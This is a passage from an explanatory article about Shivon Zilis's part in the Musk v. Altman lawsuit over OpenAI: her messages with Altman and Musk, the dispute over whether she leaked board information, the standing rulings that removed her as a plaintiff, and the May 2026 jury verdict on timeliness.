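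The fullest exchange took place on 23 October 2022. Musk had texted Altman that he was "disturbed to see OpenAI with a $20B valuation" after providing most of its early money, and called it "a bait and switch". Altman forwarded the complaint to Zilis and asked what she suggested. She wasn't sure whether Musk objected to having no stock, to the company still using the OpenAI name or to its general direction. She offered to explain more by phone and advised Altman not to text back immediately. That evening Altman sent her a draft reply to read, and later told her he had sent it to Musk.

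Altman asked for Zilis's advice three months after the board learned that Musk was the father of her children. He asked her because she was close to Musk, and OpenAI says as much in its 2026 post, writing that she "helped us navigate Elon's moods". OpenAI can still object if she leaked information to Musk, but it is harder for the company to present their closeness as sinister, since Altman found it useful and knew about the children by then.

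Altman consulted Zilis again on 9 February 2023, asking, "BTW, good idea for me to tweet something nice about Elon?", according to The Daily Beast. He explained that Musk had messaged him about being missing from a photo of OpenAI's first day, and that he wanted to say how much people looked up to Musk and how critical his early contributions had been. Less than a week later, Altman posted that society "underestimates how much it owes Elon" for raising its ambitions. Musk later included the text to Zilis in an exhibit to a court filing. He can use it as evidence that Altman valued his contributions, although Altman wrote it while planning to flatter him.

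Musk formed xAI on 9 March, four weeks after that text. Zilis's texts about resigning do not show whether she already knew of his plans on 9 February. If she did, she let Altman ask how to please Musk while knowing that Musk was preparing to compete with him.

### After she resigned

Zilis is not in the main exchange on Field's list from the months after she resigned. In May 2023 Musk, Altman, Birchall and Musk's lawyer Alex Spiro arranged by text for Spiro to visit OpenAI's headquarters and review documents about its structure and its dealings with Microsoft. "Understanding what rights Microsoft has is important," Musk wrote. Zilis had voted on the Microsoft agreement only months before. If she had told Musk its terms, he would have had less need to send a lawyer to read them. But Altman was in the conversation, and Musk would hardly have revealed an inside source to him.

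### The dispute over whether she was an informant

OpenAI's lawyers argued that Zilis was Musk's source inside the organisation. William Savitt told reporters that Musk had left the board but had a relationship with Zilis that put her in a position to pass him information, "which she did" (Wang 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Zilis denied discussing her OpenAI work with Musk while she was a director, and testified that the relationship had not affected her conduct on the board. Musk's side bases its claim that she acted independently on this testimony.

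Savitt is right about 2017 and 2018, and Zilis barely disputes it. She testified that she had often told Musk and Teller about her conversations with the other founders, according to Local News Matters, and that she sometimes kept them informed after Musk left. But Savitt gave no dates, so a listener could easily apply his remark to her board service. Some press accounts are also unclear about dates. Zilis texted Musk about two years before she joined the board to ask whether to stay close and friendly. Hinchliffe mentions this after describing the founding of xAI in 2023 and says only that it happened "at one point", so a reader would naturally suppose that Zilis was a director when she asked.

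For the board years, the case against Zilis still depends on inferring from her earlier conduct, as Lopatto does. The little evidence from those years slightly favors her, because it shows that Musk could learn a good deal about OpenAI's plans without her. When he complained about the valuation in 2022, he sent Altman a link to a news article about OpenAI's talks with Microsoft, so he had at least one public source for what he knew. Altman had also asked Musk for advice in October 2020 about another Microsoft investment.

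Whether Zilis was independent and whether she leaked to Musk are separate questions. She could have voted as she thought best and told him about it afterwards, or told him nothing and still weighed his interests when she voted. Her vote for the Microsoft agreement suggests independence, but it doesn't show what she told him.

Both sides chose which messages to publicise. OpenAI put the 2017 texts about Musk's demand for a majority on its own website, and Musk's lawyers filed Altman's text about praising him. Authentic messages are good evidence of what people wrote and knew at the time, but a selection of them doesn't reliably show what was typical. It also leaves out conversations that nobody wrote down. For example, Musk ended the 2018 exchange about Hassabis by saying they could speak by phone that evening. He and Zilis later had children together, and he saw her regularly, so they had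 little need to text about anything sensitive.

OpenAI had good reason to look for a leak from her board years, and its lawyers could demand her messages. If they had found a damaging one, they would probably have confronted her with it, and neither Lopatto nor Local News Matters reports that they did. This counts in her favour only to the extent that she handed over everything. In October 2025 OpenAI was still pressing her and Musk for more documents, according to MLex's *Former OpenAI board member Zilis releases chats with Musk* (2025). OpenAI's side also asked a magistrate judge to make Zilis and Birchall sit for second depositions if they missed a deadline. According to The Daily Beast, Musk's lawyers replied that the two had already provided large numbers of texts and emails.

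## Court filings and rulings: Zilis as plaintiff and witness

Zilis became a co-plaintiff in Musk v. Altman on 14 November 2024, when Musk's lawyers filed an amended complaint with 26 claims. She joined three of them, all derivative claims, which a person brings on an organisation's behalf, usually against those who run it. One was that Altman and Brockman had breached their duties to the nonprofit, and another was that Microsoft and OpenAI's for-profit companies had helped them do so. The third was for self-dealing, in which directors profit from the organisation's own transactions. She was a plaintiff for about six months. After that, an email she had written in 2017 helped persuade the judge to let Musk's fraud claim proceed.

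### The membership argument

Few people can sue in a charity's name. Toberoff and Parkkinen argued that Zilis could because she had been a member of the nonprofit. Under OpenAI's bylaws, they wrote, every director was a member, and members could elect directors and vote on mergers, changes to the bylaws and any sale of substantially all the assets. Some of the deals she was challenging dated from her time as a director, so in their view she could sue over them even though she had since left.

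The difficulty was a clause in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, stating that the corporation "shall not have any members". The lawyers answered that this clause conflicted with Delaware charity law and that the bylaws provided no other way to elect directors. They were probably right that directors were members. OpenAI described its directors that way in its 2023 tax return, and in its October 2025 motion it called Musk a former "director and member". OpenAI argued in the motion that Musk could not rely on California's law on charitable appeals because that law does not cover appeals within a charity's own membership.

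Other parts of the argument were weaker. The lawyers dated Zilis's membership from 11 March 2019, but the tax returns suggest that she joined the board in 2020. If so, neither she nor Musk was a member when OpenAI set up its capped-profit subsidiary or when Microsoft made its first investment, of $1 billion, in July 2019. She would still have been a member at the time of the 2023 agreement. The lawyers also wrote that she and Musk had lost their membership because they tried to repair the damage to the nonprofit. But Zilis said in her deposition and in texts to a friend that she left because Musk was starting a competitor.

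### The standing rulings

On 4 March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Zilis and Musk lacked standing, the legal right to bring their claim, even if they had once been members (*Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). She therefore did not need to decide whether the certificate or the bylaws prevailed. They had sued for self-dealing under section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which allows the attorney general to sue. If the attorney general is part of the case, the corporation, a current director or officer, a member, or someone the attorney general has authorised can also sue. The judge read "member" to mean a current member, and Zilis had left two years earlier. Zilis and Musk had asked the attorney general, Rob Bonta, for authorisation, but he had not yet replied. He later turned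 Musk down, according to OpenAI.

Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, dismissed the other two derivative claims on 1 May "for the same reasons", in two sentences, and did not let the plaintiffs amend them. The list in section 5233 is about self-dealing, and she did not explain why the same rule applied to claims for breach of duty. OpenAI cites a 2023 decision of California's supreme court, *Turner v. Victoria*, for the rule that past directors cannot sue under a related section of the code. The court ruled for a former director in that case, but that director had sued while still in office and then lost the seat, whereas Zilis had left before she sued.

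Former directors may have a grievance or a new loyalty, which is a good practical reason to stop them from starting such suits. Zilis worked for the owner of xAI, a competitor of OpenAI. xAI was a plaintiff in the same complaint and said that OpenAI's conduct had made it harder to raise money and hire scientists. The same lawyers represented all three plaintiffs, so they were suing OpenAI for a competitor while also claiming, through Zilis, to act in the nonprofit's interest.

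The rule also has a drawback when a charity's directors are its only members, because a director who resigns in protest or loses a vote to stay on can no longer sue on its behalf. Outsiders then depend largely on the attorney general. In this case, Bonta did not join as a plaintiff and asked the court to dismiss him.

Musk stayed in the case because he had claims of his own. The judge treated him as a settlor, a person who puts property into a trust, and allowed him to argue that OpenAI had broken the conditions of his gifts. Zilis had brought only derivative claims, made on the nonprofit's behalf, so she had none left. Toberoff and Parkkinen's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on 22 May, lists only Musk and xAI as plaintiffs. The lawyers said in a footnote that the dismissed claims were preserved even though the complaint did not repeat them. That left open an appeal over the derivative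 claims, but Zilis was no longer a party when the trial began.

### Suing over a partnership she had approved

Toberoff and Parkkinen traced the harm to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which they accused of "looting" the nonprofit, and wrote that "Microsoft is now OpenAI, and OpenAI, Microsoft." This made the complaint awkward for Zilis to join, because she had voted to extend that partnership less than two years before. The trial coverage includes no explanation from her for the change.

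Her lawyers alleged in a filing that the defendants had hidden their conduct from all the plaintiffs. This could excuse her vote if management had kept important terms of the agreement from the board, but reporters' accounts of her testimony do not mention any such terms.

People who bring derivative claims must normally ask the board to act first, so the lawyers also had to explain why Zilis and Musk had not. They alleged that the defendants' side had dominated the board at all times except from July to November 2023, between Hurd's departure and Altman's return. Zilis's whole term fell outside that period, so if the allegation is true, she spent about three years on a board that the defendants' side dominated and voted for its most important deal.

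A more favourable explanation is that OpenAI's plans had changed. In 2023 the nonprofit still controlled the business, but by late 2024, according to the lawyers, OpenAI was well into becoming a for-profit company. They gave this as a reason for amending the complaint. A director could reasonably accept Microsoft's money under the old structure and object when the nonprofit was about to lose control. But the complaint attacked the partnership from its beginning, including the part Zilis had approved.

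### Was there a promise to stay a nonprofit?

Musk's fraud claim depended largely on two messages from September 2017, and Zilis wrote one of them. On 20 September, Musk ended the founders' talks about a for-profit company and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. On 22 September, Zilis emailed Musk that Altman was "great with keeping" OpenAI a nonprofit and that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". Musk's lawyers say he relied on such assurances when he gave OpenAI another $10,275,000 and paid its rent.

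Toberoff and Parkkinen also made the assurances sound firmer than they were. They listed the terms of a supposed contract between Musk and OpenAI, including that Altman had "made a firm commitment" to the nonprofit by 22 September, the day of Zilis's email. The quoted phrase comes from Musk's demand two days earlier. Zilis had reported only that Altman was happy with the structure and that Brockman would like to keep it.

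OpenAI called her email a "second-hand report" and argued that the founders had at most expressed how they felt at the time. It added that Musk had already stopped most of his funding in August, before he received the assurances he said he relied on.

The judge let the fraud claim go to trial on 15 January 2026. To prove fraud, Musk had to show that someone knowingly made a false statement, intending him to rely on it, and that he reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), the judge cited Zilis's email and a private note that Brockman wrote two months later. Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" and that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A b-corp is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

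The email was evidence of what Brockman had told Musk through Zilis, and the note was evidence that Brockman might not have meant it. But the note can also be read in Brockman's favour, since he seems to have been reluctant to make a commitment because it might prove false, which suggests he thought he had not yet made one. The judge did not have to choose between these readings at that stage, only to decide whether a jury could reasonably find for Musk.

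Bloomberg Government describes Zilis as Brockman's fellow board member in its account of the 2017 email. She was an unpaid adviser at the time and joined the board more than two years later. Readers might therefore mistake the email for a statement on the nonprofit's behalf, but Zilis had no authority to commit OpenAI to anything.

Zilis conceded when she testified in May 2026 that she knew of no promise that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. This is strong evidence against Musk's account, because the concession hurt her own employer and she had carried messages between him and the other founders during the weeks when, according to him, they gave their assurances. Her testimony also fits OpenAI's account that in early October 2017 she was still passing on Musk's demand that Brockman and Sutskever commit to the nonprofit. He would have had little reason to ask if he thought they had already committed.

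The concession did not settle the charitable trust claim, because Musk and Altman also dealt with each other directly. Musk argued that he had given money for a specific charitable purpose, on the conditions that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. He could try to prove those conditions with emails dating back to 2015 that had nothing to do with Zilis. In March 2025 the judge called whether a trust existed a "toss-up". In January 2026 she still found the evidence unclear, but rejected OpenAI's argument that Musk had lost the right to sue by donating through intermediaries.

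### What Musk knew, and when

By trial, the timing of the lawsuit had become as important as the alleged promise. A statute of limitations sets a deadline for bringing a claim, often counted from when the plaintiff knew or should have known of the harm. For fraud, according to the cases OpenAI cites, the period starts once a person learns facts that should make them suspicious enough to investigate. Musk filed his first complaint on 5 August 2024, so for a claim with a three-year limit, he had to show that the period had not started before 5 August 2021.

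OpenAI had plenty of evidence from before that date. Zilis and Altman had kept Musk informed about the first funding round in 2018. In March 2019 Altman sent him a draft announcement of the for-profit subsidiary. Musk, who had declined to invest, asked Altman to "be explicit" that Musk had no financial interest in it. OpenAI announced Microsoft's first investment that July, and Altman consulted Musk about another in 2020.

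Zilis's closeness to Musk therefore hurt his case, largely regardless of whether she had betrayed OpenAI. The more she told him in 2018, the harder it was for him to argue that he learned of the for-profit plans too late to have sued earlier. Her denial that she discussed OpenAI's business with him while she was a director helped him a little, because it implied he had one fewer source of information in 2020 and 2021.

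Musk answered that knowing about the subsidiary did not mean he knew OpenAI had abandoned its purpose. In 2019 the nonprofit was still in control and investors' returns were capped. He argued that the decisive breach was Microsoft's $10 billion agreement in 2023, well within three years of his lawsuit. His "bait and switch" complaint to Altman in October 2022 gives this argument some support.

In May 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers declined to dismiss the fraud claim as filed too late, because Altman's 2019 email about the first for-profit entity did not concern the nonprofit itself. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports that she later denied summary judgment on the same issue because Musk's timeline put his claims within the three-year window. At a hearing in January 2026, she said she would put the question to the jury, according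 to PYMNTS's *Judge Clears Way for Jury Trial in Musk's Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

The fraud claims were no longer in the case by the time of the verdict. MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026) lists fraud and constructive fraud among the claims that the January ruling sent to trial, but Good Morning America (2026) lists only unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust against OpenAI. The jury also had before it a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. The dates below were calculated by counting back from the filings.

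| Claim | Time limit | Cut-off date |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust, against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | Three years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment, against the same defendants | Two or three years, according to OpenAI, depending on the legal theory | 5 August 2022 or 5 August 2021 |
| Aiding and abetting the breach, against Microsoft | Three years, if the limit for the main claim applied | 14 November 2021, since Musk added Microsoft later |

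The shorter limit for unjust enrichment, two years, applies to a quasi-contract claim, in which a court orders repayment out of fairness although the parties had no contract. OpenAI argued that the two years began no later than Musk's last payment. His contributions to the rent ended in September 2020, so by that argument the deadline passed in September 2022, almost two years before he sued. If the claim depended on fraud, the limit was three years, and the parties again disputed when Musk had reason to be suspicious.

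### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late on both claims against OpenAI and its founders. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they were unanimous and deliberated for less than two hours. The claim against Microsoft also failed because, according to Local News Matters, it depended on the charitable trust claim.

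The jury was advisory, so the judge decided the case. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that she accepted the verdict the same day. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", according to Michigan Public (2026), and dismissed the claims as untimely.

The Daily Journal quoted OpenAI's lawyer, Savitt, as saying the jury had found that Musk's stories were "stories, not facts". That fairly describes the jurors' view of Musk's timeline, but it goes too far if applied to the rest of his case. They did not decide whether his donations had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had breached it, or whether anyone had profited unjustly. Zilis's 2017 email mattered most to the fraud claim, which the jurors did not assess because it was no longer before them.

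The jurors also did not reach OpenAI's defence of "unclean hands", the rule that a court may refuse to help a plaintiff who has behaved improperly in the same matter. OpenAI based this defence on Musk's attempts to hire away its staff for a competing AI business. Zilis's messages were relevant because she had discussed with Musk in 2018 whether he could recruit Sutskever. No claim in the case required a finding on whether she had breached a duty to OpenAI.

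Musk vowed to appeal, according to Bennett and Holmes's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. In court, his lawyer reserved the right to appeal, and the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). When Musk should have known of the harm is largely a question of fact, and appeal courts rarely overturn a trial court's findings of fact. The rulings against Zilis on standing concern questions of law, which an appeal court would consider afresh, but even if it revived her claims, her departure from the board would still be a problem. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether an appeal is under way.
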